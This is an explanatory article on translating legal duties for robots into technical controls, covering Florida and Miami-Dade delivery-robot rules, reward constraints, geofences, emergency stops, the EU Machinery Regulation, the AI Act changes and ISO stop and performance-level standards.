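# Translating legal constraints into technical controls for robots: reward constraints, geofencing and emergency stops

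## Legal duties, technical controls and kinds of guarantee

Translating legal constraints into technical controls means turning the legal duties of robots, and of the people who make and run them, into mechanisms that limit what the robots do. If a statute forbids a robot to enter a road, someone still has to convert that rule into a boundary on a map, a limit in the software or a circuit that applies the brakes. Some laws, such as the European Union's machinery regulation, require particular controls, but many state a duty and leave the engineering open. The conversion therefore involves choices that no legislature made, and the finished control often covers less than the duty.

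### Authority, safety and proportionality

Here, authority means the legal limits on where a robot may act, what it may do there and whose orders it must follow. The small wheeled robots that deliver meals and parcels along sidewalks are an everyday example. Florida's statute, which the Florida Senate publishes as *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers*, lets them use sidewalks and crosswalks. They may enter a public highway only as far as a crossing requires, and may run only while an operator actively controls or monitors them. A 2026 bill, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220*, would have tightened that last condition by requiring a human operator capable of both controlling and monitoring the robot, but it died in March.

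A safety duty is a legal duty to prevent or reduce harm to people and property. For example, the Florida statute requires the robot to have brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop.

The legal principle of proportionality requires that force or intrusion be necessary for a legitimate aim and not excessive in relation to it. Suppose a care home buys a robot that patrols the bedrooms at night to find residents who have fallen. The aim is legitimate, but streaming video of every sleeper to an outside company would probably fail the test if a heat sensor could detect a person on the floor. Engineers find this kind of duty the hardest to handle because it requires comparing a benefit with an intrusion, and no instrument measures either. Authority, by contrast, can often be reduced to a place or a person, and safety to a distance or a speed.

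### Rules and standards

Duties also differ in form. A rule specifies in advance what is allowed. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit, where whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they went faster than 65 mph. A standard, such as reasonable care, requires a judgement in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards.

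A programmer must set a robot's numerical values before it sets off, but a court decides what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, if it decides at all. A programmer working under a legal standard therefore has to write their own rule, which will be too strict in some situations and too lax in others.

Florida's law on delivery robots mixes rules and standards. The 10 mph maximum speed in its definition of the machine is a rule. The duty to "not unreasonably interfere" with pedestrians or traffic is a standard. The duty to yield to pedestrians is hard to program as a rule, although it looks like one.

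### From legal text to measurable quantity

To apply a law to a robot, an engineer first turns the legal text into a requirement, which is a plain statement of what the robot must do. The engineer then chooses a measurable quantity that shows whether the robot meets the requirement, builds a control that keeps the quantity within a limit, and gathers evidence of compliance.

The Florida robot has a duty to yield. The Florida Senate's published definitions for the same body of traffic law describe right-of-way as a preference between parties who approach each other with a direction, speed and proximity that threaten a collision. The definition specifies no distance. It also does not quite fit the robot, because it covers vehicles and pedestrians, and that law does not ordinarily count a delivery robot as a vehicle.

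A pedestrian is "any person afoot", which, read literally, excludes somebody in a wheelchair. According to Miami-Dade TPO's *Florida Pedestrian Law Enforcement Guide* (2019), custom extends the term to people in wheelchairs and on skates, skateboards and foot-powered scooters, and a person riding a human-powered vehicle along a sidewalk also has a pedestrian's rights. A camera system that recognised only upright, walking figures would miss some of the people the guide covers.

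The engineer must next write the requirement, which means deciding what counts as yielding. A robot that stops in the middle of a narrow sidewalk avoids a collision but still forces a wheelchair user to go around it through traffic. Infobae's *Coral Gables aprueba nuevas reglas para robots de delivery* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Rhonda Anderson, vice-mayor of Coral Gables, a city near Miami. She said that the robots there do not move aside for people with disabilities and sit in the middle of the sidewalk even where it is wide. "Stop for pedestrians" and "leave pedestrians room to pass" are both faithful readings of the duty, but they lead to different robot behavior. From here on, "interpretation gap" refers to the existence of several faithful ways to turn one legal rule into a measurable limit. Coral Gables responded in June 2026 with a speed cap of 11 km/h (about 7 mph) and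 a duty to yield "always", which makes the duty firmer but does not settle what it requires.

If the engineer chooses stopping, the natural quantity to measure is distance. A robot moving at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *b* travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. In that time, a pedestrian walking straight towards it at speed *u* covers *u*(*t* + *v*/*b*). The robot must begin reacting while the gap between them is larger than the sum of these two distances.

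Miami-Dade County, which contains Coral Gables, drafted an ordinance that would limit delivery robots to 8 mph on ordinary sidewalks and 6 mph in crowded areas, according to Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a robot takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. To stop before meeting a pedestrian who walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second, it needs a gap of about 8.4 metres at the higher limit and 5.9 metres at the lower. For a jogger at 4 metres per second, the gap needed at 8 mph is about 14 metres.

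A robot that stopped for everybody within 14 metres could not make deliveries on a busy street. The engineer will want to narrow the condition, perhaps to people on a predicted collision course, but each narrowing makes the robot more useful and leaves more encounters outside the limit. Distance is also a poor measure of compliance because it tracks collisions, whereas the legal duty is to give way. In MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*, Chicago resident John Roberts describes how a family walk turned into dodging a delivery robot. If the robot kept its distance only because the family moved, its log would show a success even though the robot had not given way.

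The law applies to pedestrians who are present, but a robot can respond only to those it detects, and detection can fail when someone steps out from behind a van or stands where no sensor points. This is the grounding gap, the difference between the facts a robot perceives and the facts on which the law depends. The outcome of a lawsuit in Arizona may depend on this gap. According to the complaint, as recounted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*, a Starship Technologies robot crossed in front of Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant, in September 2023, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. The complaint alleges defective sensors and software, and a failure to yield. It also alleges that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. These are allegations rather than findings, but they show why an engineer who measures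 only the clearance in front of the robot has left out part of the duty.

### Where a control acts

After choosing a quantity and a limit, the engineer has to decide where in the robot to enforce them. In many recent robots, the central software is a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The policy is often a neural network, which engineers train, usually in simulation, by adjusting it to maximise a number called the reward. A delivery robot might gain reward for progress towards the customer and lose some whenever it comes too close to a simulated pedestrian.

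A reward constraint is a legal or safety limit applied during training, either as a penalty within the reward or as a separate cost function with an upper limit. Once the robot is deployed, the constraint remains only as a tendency in the policy. Unless the designers add another control, nothing on board checks whether the robot's next movement respects the limit.

Other controls act while the robot runs. A planner, the software that chooses a route or path, can reject any path that breaks a limit. A filter between the policy and the motors can replace a dangerous command with a safe one. Limits that a robot may never break are usually called *hard*, and limits that it is only penalized for breaking are called *soft*. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft penalties in training, so that the robot learns efficiently, and a hard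 filter at run time. This advice seems sound for a duty such as yielding, although hard filters, according to the review, need accurate models and tend to make a robot overcautious.

A geofence is a boundary in map coordinates that either triggers a warning to a machine or stops it from crossing. It is usually part of the robot's planning software or of a separate check on the robot's position. Geofences suit limits of authority because those often concern places. Chicago has banned delivery robots from two small areas, and an operator can draw those areas on a map. WLRN's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026) describes how the Miami-Dade draft would have kept robots out of school zones while the lower school speed limit applied, which requires a geofence that is active only at those times. A geofence compares the boundary with the robot's estimate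 of its own position, so an error of a few metres can put the machine in the road while the software still places it on the sidewalk. A geofence does almost nothing to make a robot yield to pedestrians, since they move and the map does not show them.

An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers to halt a hazardous movement, and it overrides all other functions. It should work outside the learned software, so that a fault in the policy cannot disable it. It could use the controlled-stop brakes in Florida's statute, but the statute's braking clause does not require a button or a person to press it. An emergency stop helps only when somebody notices the danger in time. At 8 mph a robot travels more than three and a half metres every second, which leaves a remote operator watching through a camera little time to react.

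### Evidence and what it can guarantee

Evidence of compliance can come from test runs, the robot's logs, mathematical proofs or accident reports. The Miami-Dade draft relied partly on accident reports. It would have required operators to supervise their robots in real time and report any incident involving injury or property damage within 24 hours. Such reports would not record a family stepping aside for a robot, so they could not be used to check whether the robots yield.

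Checking compliance also costs money. A county analysis that Infobae cites estimated that two inspectors and a clerk would cost $251,773 a year, which permits and fines might not cover. Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026) reports that the plan had stalled by early December 2026 because county code bars a scheme that costs more than its fees bring in.

The value of the evidence depends on the guarantee it supports. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks guarantees for learning robots as hard, probabilistic or soft, and includes limits on an average in the soft group. For legal purposes, it is better to separate limits on an average from claims that rest on tests alone, which gives four kinds of guarantee.

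The strongest kind of guarantee holds in every case that meets its stated assumptions. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, on models that combine a robot's control decisions with its physical motion. One property they proved is "passive safety", which means that the robot never collides with anything while it is moving, so a collision can occur only if something runs into it when it has stopped. The proof assumes that the robot behaves as the model does and that obstacles move no faster than some maximum speed. It holds for any maximum, but whoever installs the controller has to choose one, and a value based on walkers would not cover a jogger. Because a passively safe robot may still stop where others cannot avoid hitting it, the researchers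 also proved a stronger property, that the robot leaves others enough room to avoid a collision themselves. Their version for robots with limited sensor coverage makes the robot responsible for only part of its surroundings, such as the front and sides, so it would not protect someone standing behind a robot that reverses.

A guarantee with a bounded failure rate allows violations but caps their probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a form in which the robot stays within a safe set of conditions throughout a run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen by the designer. If δ is one in a thousand per trip, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips would have, on average, no more than ten with a violation.

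A guarantee that holds only on average can permit serious individual violations. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a robot spends too close to someone, and the limit is an average of a tenth of a second per trip. A fleet meets the limit if every trip includes a tenth of a second of crowding. It also meets it if 999 trips are perfect and on the thousandth the robot presses against a pedestrian for 100 seconds. If the limit were instead one trip in a hundred with any crowding, the first fleet would fail and the second would pass. With a carefully chosen cost, a limit on the average can imply a limit on the probability of a violation, but the two are not equivalent. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes limits on expected cost as giving up strict guarantees in exchange for long-run or average ones. Such limits can fit the law poorly. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably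 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a limit on the number of crashes per run as an example of a soft constraint for a mobile robot, but Florida's duty to yield contains no such allowance.

A guarantee based only on tests is limited to the conditions tested. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain (a proof cannot show that its model is realistic). Tests can support a bound on the failure rate if the test trips are a fair sample of later ones. Even then, a thousand trips without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about three in a thousand. If all thousand trips took place on dry weekday mornings, that figure does not apply to a wet Saturday night.

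## The EU Machinery Regulation: one law that asks for limits on learning, zones and stops

Florida's delivery-robot statute sets few engineering requirements beyond a top speed and brakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires limits on what a machine may learn, boundaries on where it may move and devices that stop it.

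The Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides still give 14 January, but a list of corrections by the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions shows that the EU later corrected that date. The two laws do not overlap. The German testing company TÜV NORD explains in *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that a machine that reaches the market on 19 January must meet the old law, while one that arrives a day later must meet the new one. The EU's consolidated text of 29 May 2026 adds two definitions for market emergencies and leaves the clauses on learning, zones and stops unchanged. It predates an amendment of July 2026 that changes how the law will treat AI.

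### Who must comply, and which robots fall outside

The Regulation requires a manufacturer to assess a machine's risks and meet the "essential health and safety requirements" in Annex III before selling the machine or using one it has built for itself. If an objective can't be achieved with the state of the art, the machine must come as close to it as possible. Annex III also requires the manufacturer to design hazards out first, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about the rest.

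Article 2 excludes weapons, machinery specially designed for the military or police, and motor vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law. It also excludes transport by air, water and rail, and aeronautical products to the extent that EU aviation law covers the same requirements. The Regulation therefore doesn't cover robotaxis or armed police robots, but it does cover a crane mounted on a lorry. The exclusion for household appliances under EU electrical or radio law probably exempts most robot vacuum cleaners.

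It is less clear how the Regulation applies to sidewalk delivery robots. According to the recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of the original EU text, the Regulation covers road vehicles that have no EU law of their own, except for risks from travelling on public roads. A European version of the Florida robot would probably need a compliant control system, but the Regulation might not govern how the robot yields at a crossing.

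### Limits on learning

Part of Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some degree of autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not cause it to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer, rather than the legislature, sets these limits when it defines what the machine is for and where it may move.

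A limit on movement space is easy to turn into a control. A robot arm's software can reject any target outside a set volume, and a geofence can do the same for a mobile robot. The task is harder to define precisely. Suppose a manufacturer defines a warehouse robot's task as moving boxes from shelves to a conveyor belt, and the robot learns to clear a blocked aisle by pushing a trolley aside. It has stayed within its movement space, but whether it has stayed within its task depends on how broadly one reads the definition. A list of permitted operations would stop the robot from adding a new operation, but not from finding a new way to perform a permitted one.

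The wording is absolute, but a reward constraint only makes the trained policy tend to comply, so it fits poorly on its own. Checking every movement at run time fits better.

Another rule in section 1.2.1 applies to every machine, whether or not it learns. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping a saw when somebody opens its guard. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the ban expressly includes the learning phase.

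One way to address this safety duty is to let the learning process adjust the policy but give it no access to the controller that caps speed or force. An assessor can check that separation without understanding what the policy has learned. However, locked settings do not guarantee safe behavior. A robot that learns to take corners faster while staying under its speed cap may reach a blind corner too fast to stop for a person stepping out. The lock is sufficient only if the manufacturer chose limits that remain safe whatever the policy learns.

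The rules on risk assessment help only in part. The assessment must include hazards from later changes in the machine's behavior if, at the time of sale, they are foreseeable as part of an evolution that the manufacturer intends. If the machine learns a trick that nobody foresaw, the general duty to prevent hazardous situations still applies, but the manufacturer has no specific hazard to assess.

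It must also be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine to maintain its inherent safety. Someone must therefore be able to overrule what the machine has learned, but the clause doesn't specify who or how quickly. A manufacturer could provide an override on the robot, a remote update, or an earlier version of the policy that a technician can restore. On a loose reading, the machine is correctable even if the technician arrives the next morning, but that would be too late to protect a person standing in its path.

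A self-evolving machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep that data for a year. Any machine must keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years. Both records are only for proving compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, and the clause gives an injured worker no right to see them.

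The Regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning after its sale clearly qualifies, but many trained robots leave the factory with a fixed policy, and it is unclear whether those qualify too. The answer affects costs, because self-evolving systems that use machine learning for safety functions always need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, takes the broad view that any machine using machine learning for safety functions needs this approval. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, industry groups have asked the Commission to postpone the AI and cybersecurity provisions. They complain, among other things, that disagreement over which products fall into the category can affect a machine's basic architecture.

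### The emergency stop

Section 1.2.4.3 requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device. It exempts portable hand-held or hand-guided machines, and machines on which the device would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. The device must be easy to see and reach, and it must work in every operating mode. Once someone presses it, the stop command must last until the device is deliberately released. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. An inspector can check most of these requirements by pressing the button.

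The central requirement is much less definite. The device must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", but the quickest stop might create a risk by making a robot arm drop its load or a humanoid robot fall on somebody. Engineers can choose among several classes of stop, which differ in whether and when the power goes off, but the clause does not prescribe one or set a maximum stopping time or distance.

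Where necessary, the device must trigger protective movements or allow somebody to trigger them. For example, a gripper that has trapped a hand may have to open. Stopping a machine therefore does not always put it in a safe state, meaning a condition in which it poses no unacceptable risk.

The section also requires an emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them. For example, a manufacturer cannot leave a blade unguarded just because an emergency stop is within reach.

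For robots that travel, section 3.3.3 provides that "Section 1.2.4 does not apply to the travelling function." This exclusion covers the whole section on stopping, including the emergency stop. A robotic lawnmower would therefore need an emergency stop for its blade under section 1.2.4.3, while section 3.3.3 would govern its wheels.

Section 3.3.3 requires self-propelled machines to slow down, stop and stay put safely at every speed, load and gradient the manufacturer allows. The driver must have a main braking device and, where safety requires it, an independent emergency device. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part develops a detectable fault, or an expected validation signal does not arrive in time.

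Most of these provisions assume a driver. For driverless robots, Annex III requires safe braking but does not expressly require a button that lets a bystander stop the wheels. A manufacturer may still fit one because its risk assessment or a technical standard calls for it.

### Zones, detection and remote supervision

Section 3 of Annex III sets special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which the EU defines as mobile machinery whose essential safety functions work in its travel and working area without constant operator involvement. To keep people safe, the manufacturer can confine the machine to an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or equip it to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment determines whether the machine needs one or both of these measures.

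An enclosed zone keeps the robot in, as a geofence does, but it must also protect people who might walk into it. A geofence is a line on the robot's map, so it would probably not be enough by itself, but it might be if combined with light beams that stop the machine when a person crosses them.

The detection option requires devices "intended to detect" people. The clause sets no range or success rate, and a camera that misses one person in a thousand is still intended to detect people. The clause also does not specify how the machine must respond, though the general ban on hazardous situations implies that the machine must slow down, stop or steer away. The grounding gap remains open because the manufacturer has to decide how many missed detections are too many.

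Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive information and give limited orders. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. This limits the human's authority as well as the robot's, since the supervisor may not take over the steering to save time. Developers could implement this limit with a remote interface that accepts only the permitted commands. The machine must also keep performing its own safety functions while it follows an order, so a command to start should not override a sensor that has detected somebody in the way.

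The machine must be unable to operate if the supervisory function is not active. Nobody has to watch it continuously, because the definition describes the surveillance as "non permanent". Florida's statute appears stricter, since it requires an operator to actively control or monitor the robot. Under the European text, the machine instead alerts the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. An engineer can program alarms for known dangers, such as a blocked sensor. For unforeseen ones, the best substitute may be an alarm triggered by a general sign of trouble, such as the robot making no progress for a minute.

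One condition could cause harm if an engineer applied it literally. The supervisory function may allow its permitted orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This is sensible for starting a machine, but stopping is also a permitted order, so a literal design would block the remote stop when the camera or the person detector failed, which is when a supervisor might need it most. Other clauses reduce the danger by requiring that a lost connection not create a hazardous situation and that protective devices either remain fully effective or give a stop command. Applying the visibility condition only to starting and moving the machine would be safer, but it departs from the wording.

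### How harmonised standards fill in the open words

Terms such as "as quickly as possible" get much of their practical meaning from harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the law. According to the European Commission's formal request for machinery standards, the presumption applies once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. Manufacturers may choose another solution, but must then show that it is adequate. Although these documents are called standards, many of their provisions are rules in the legal sense, such as a maximum force or a prescribed test.

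This work is late for learning machines. In January 2025 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for new standards on self-evolving machines and autonomous mobile machinery. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a first deadline of 20 January 2026. Guidance on AI was still pending three months after that date, according to the draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

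The minutes also describe a review of about 670 existing standards that the Commission may carry over to the new law. It plans to attach restrictions to standards that do not cover new requirements such as AI safety, so a manufacturer could not rely on the presumption for those requirements. In April the Commission had not yet published its first list of standards under the Regulation. It is also preparing a non-binding guide to the Regulation.

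A technical standard can also conflict with the law it supports. At the April meeting, France objected to a draft revision of ISO 12100, a basic standard on machine safety. The draft would accept other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical, but France reads the Regulation as requiring physical barriers. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only compliant solution. France also raised a formal objection to a harmonised standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing data on rollover accidents. A manufacturer can therefore follow a harmonised standard and still build a machine that a government considers unsafe.

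Until AI standards appear, manufacturers have to justify the numbers they choose. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise them to avoid liability by basing risk assessments on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology.

### The AI Act's stop button and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also has a stop provision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

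The stop in Article 14 differs from the emergency stop in the Machinery Regulation. It is for the person assigned to oversee the AI system, whereas anyone close enough can press an emergency stop. Article 14 also deals with halting the AI system, which may not be enough on a robot. If the stop button only switched off the policy, the robot could keep rolling or fall over unless another controller took over.

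Under the original plan, high-risk AI in machinery would have had to comply with both laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, ended that plan. On 27 July 2026, it removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, will apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts under powers granted by the legislature and which Parliament or the Council can block.

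The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, along with its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. In the meantime, a high-risk system that meets harmonised standards under the AI Act is presumed to satisfy the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements.

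The EU justified the change by citing possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector. Ahmadi and Haas say the change mainly replaces two cumulative sets of rules with one sector-specific set that gives equivalent protection. Industry has welcomed the change, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. A single annex could also make it easier to reconcile Article 14's halt in a safe state with the Machinery Regulation's requirement for the quickest stop that adds no risk.

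The change was nevertheless contentious for a long time and came at short notice, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German occupational safety body KAN. The European Trade Union Confederation argues against the change in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages and no record shows why. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicated work, that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards, and that technical standards cannot create protections missing from the law. The Omnibus's own recitals support the first argument by listing AI Act provisions that let companies build AI checks into existing risk and quality procedures.

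Other parts of the confederation's case are weaker. It claims that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. That is largely true of data governance and bias, but section 1.2.1 already limits self-evolving machines and requires records of safety-related decisions. The confederation also describes a two-year limbo, but the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products generally until 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had not been moved. The move matters more if the Commission is late, because the AI Act's duties would have taken effect on that date without further legislation, whereas the new machinery requirements will not exist until the Commission adopts them.

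The confederation also worries that narrowing the term "safety component" further could exclude important systems. The Omnibus has already clarified that AI intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance does not serve a safety function. The forklift's automatic brake would still count as a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. A pedestrian warning sold as driver assistance could be harder to classify, although the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people.

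The duties that the Commission must transfer do not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Machinery Regulation governs how manufacturers design and sell machines, so it can require a machine to have a stop button but cannot require the organisation using it to assign a trained person to operate the button. Member States may add rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as those rules do not allow modifications that are incompatible with the Regulation.

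## An industrial robot arm: how an emergency stop is built and measured

The Machinery Regulation does not specify the engineering details of an emergency stop. For industrial robot arms, engineers find these details in technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical equipment.

### From the button to standstill

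An electric arm that stacks boxes inside a fenced cell might have an emergency stop button beside the gate. The standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop.

The emergency stop button typically has two contacts, each in its own circuit, and the arm can run only while current flows through both. Pressing the button breaks both circuits, and a cut cable also stops the arm because it interrupts the current. An earlier edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* required "direct opening action", meaning that the push itself forces the contacts apart without relying on a spring.

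Both circuits lead to a safety relay, which switches off its outputs if either circuit opens. Larger installations often use a programmable safety controller instead. In a circuit published by the switch manufacturer IDEC, the relay cuts power to the motor by opening two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches held closed by electromagnets. The contactors are in series, so one can still break the circuit if the other has welded shut.

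A drive, the electronics that feed a motor, can do the same job without contactors through a function called safe torque off. In Schneider Electric's *Application Examples STO*, when the signals on two separate inputs drop to zero, the motor can no longer generate torque. A motor that is already turning then slows down only through friction, gravity and similar forces.

An arm holding a box in the air may sink under gravity once its motors stop producing torque. *Safety Concept (S300)*, a document from the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen, therefore requires a mechanical block, such as a holding brake, on any drive with a hanging load. Springs usually press such a brake closed and an electric current holds it open, so a loss of power applies it.

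The button then latches in the pressed position. As under the Machinery Regulation, releasing it must not restart the arm. Somebody has to give a separate start command, because the person at the gate may not see a colleague behind the machine. According to the published overview of ISO 13850, the operating instructions must also require an inspection of the machine before anybody resets the button.

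### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake, then removes power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to brake, but leaves the power on so that they can hold the arm still. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* notes that people often confuse stop categories with emergency stops. The category describes how a machine stops, whatever the reason.

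ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and the designer chooses between them in the risk assessment. Category 2 is probably excluded because it leaves the arm powered, so an electronic fault could make the arm move again while somebody is reaching into it. Category 2 suits routine interruptions, after which the arm should resume quickly. According to Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, the emergency stop button on its arms triggers a category 1 stop, while safety devices trigger a category 2 stop.

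Category 0 depends on the least equipment, but the arm may leave its planned path because each joint slows separately. Category 1 can keep the arm on its path and often stops a heavy load sooner, if the drive still works during braking. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Germany's accident insurers, describes two versions of Category 1. One monitors the deceleration and removes torque once the arm has stopped. The other removes torque after a fixed time, whether or not the arm has slowed. If that time is one second and the braking fails completely, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before it loses power.

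The designer has to settle all this in advance, because ISO 13850 requires that nobody should need to consider the consequences before pressing the button. Meeting the legal duty to avoid additional risks takes judgement, and the standard makes this the designer's responsibility so that a frightened worker does not have to decide.

### Performance levels

A stop circuit can fail. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades circuits from a to e by their rate of dangerous failures, which are those that leave a circuit unable to perform its safety function. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives level d as at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 million to 10 million hours. Level c allows up to three per million hours, and level e fewer than one per 10 million hours.

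These low rates add up across a fleet. A company that runs 1,000 arms around the clock accumulates 8.76 million hours a year and should expect between one and nine dangerous failures a year at level d. Few of them would injure anybody, because someone would also have to need the stop before a technician or a self-test found the fault. Of the kinds of guarantee described earlier, a performance level is a bounded failure rate. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, the revised standard makes this clearer by calling the figure an average frequency of failure instead of a probability.

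Hauke and colleagues explain that the designer chooses a level by asking whether the hazard could kill somebody or cause an injury that normally does not heal, whether people are exposed to it often or for long periods, and whether they could recognise the danger and get away. If an arm could kill but workers approach it only rarely, the required level is c if they could escape and d if they scarcely could. If they reach into its path more than once every 15 minutes, the required level is d if they could escape and e if they scarcely could. The upper limits on the failure rate for d and e differ by a factor of ten, so the tolerated rate depends on a judgement about whether a worker could get away.

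Reliable parts, automatic tests and duplicate channels all help a circuit reach its level. In a Category 3 design (unrelated to stop categories), no single fault disables the safety function. A Category 4 design also withstands a build-up of undetected faults.

The calculated rate leaves out some causes of failure, including programming errors and mains supply failures, which designers must deal with separately without putting a number on them. Duplicate channels do not always protect against these causes. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a power surge that makes both standard controllers in a two-channel system fail together.

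The rate also depends on how the designer defines the function. Hauke and colleagues describe a large machine on which any of 20 emergency stop buttons halts all 50 drives. The calculation includes one button, the control logic and only the drives that endanger a person standing in the worst place, three in their diagram. If each drive contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, three drives contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d, but 50 would contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is within level c. The method is reasonable because a person can stand in only one place at a time, but a machine rated at level d may fail to stop at least one of its 50 drives more often than the rating suggests.

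### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation, including grippers, fences and sensors. The 2011 editions required level d with Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 editions largely replace that blanket rule with a default level for each function. A designer may depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The new Part 1 also creates a class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and these usually need only level b.

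Part 2 requires two kinds of safety stop. The emergency stop must end all hazardous functions and defaults to level c. The protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers automatically, defaults to level d. Part 2 also requires a reduced-speed function, also at level d, that limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second or less.

The emergency stop can have the lower level, probably because it serves as a backup. Workers rely every day on the protective stop, which works without anybody noticing the danger. But Hauke and colleagues point out that people expect an emergency stop to work when the other safeguards have failed or somebody has defeated them. If both stops use the same contactors and brakes, one fault could disable both. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of rules for the company's own sites, requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent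 emergency stop. Manufacturers can also exceed the default, and a Siemens manual includes emergency stop circuits for both level c and level e.

The new editions also require a normal stop, such as for the end of a shift, which must halt the arm safely without dropping its load. This is partly to discourage workers from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

On 7 September 2026 both parts became harmonised standards under the outgoing Machinery Directive. The Commission publishes a separate list for the Machinery Regulation.

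### Stopping time and separation distance

Even a circuit that never fails takes time to stop an arm. ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), uses that time to calculate a separation distance, the minimum distance between the hazard and the place where a safeguard reacts. This distance is long enough that a person who triggers the safeguard cannot reach the hazard before the dangerous movement ends. The standard applies to devices such as light curtains and floor scanners, which trigger a protective stop.

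The current formula, as given in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, is

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *DDS* + *Z*

*K* is the person's approach speed, set at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. *T* is the total time from detection to standstill. *DDS* is the distance a body part can reach past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, and *Z* covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

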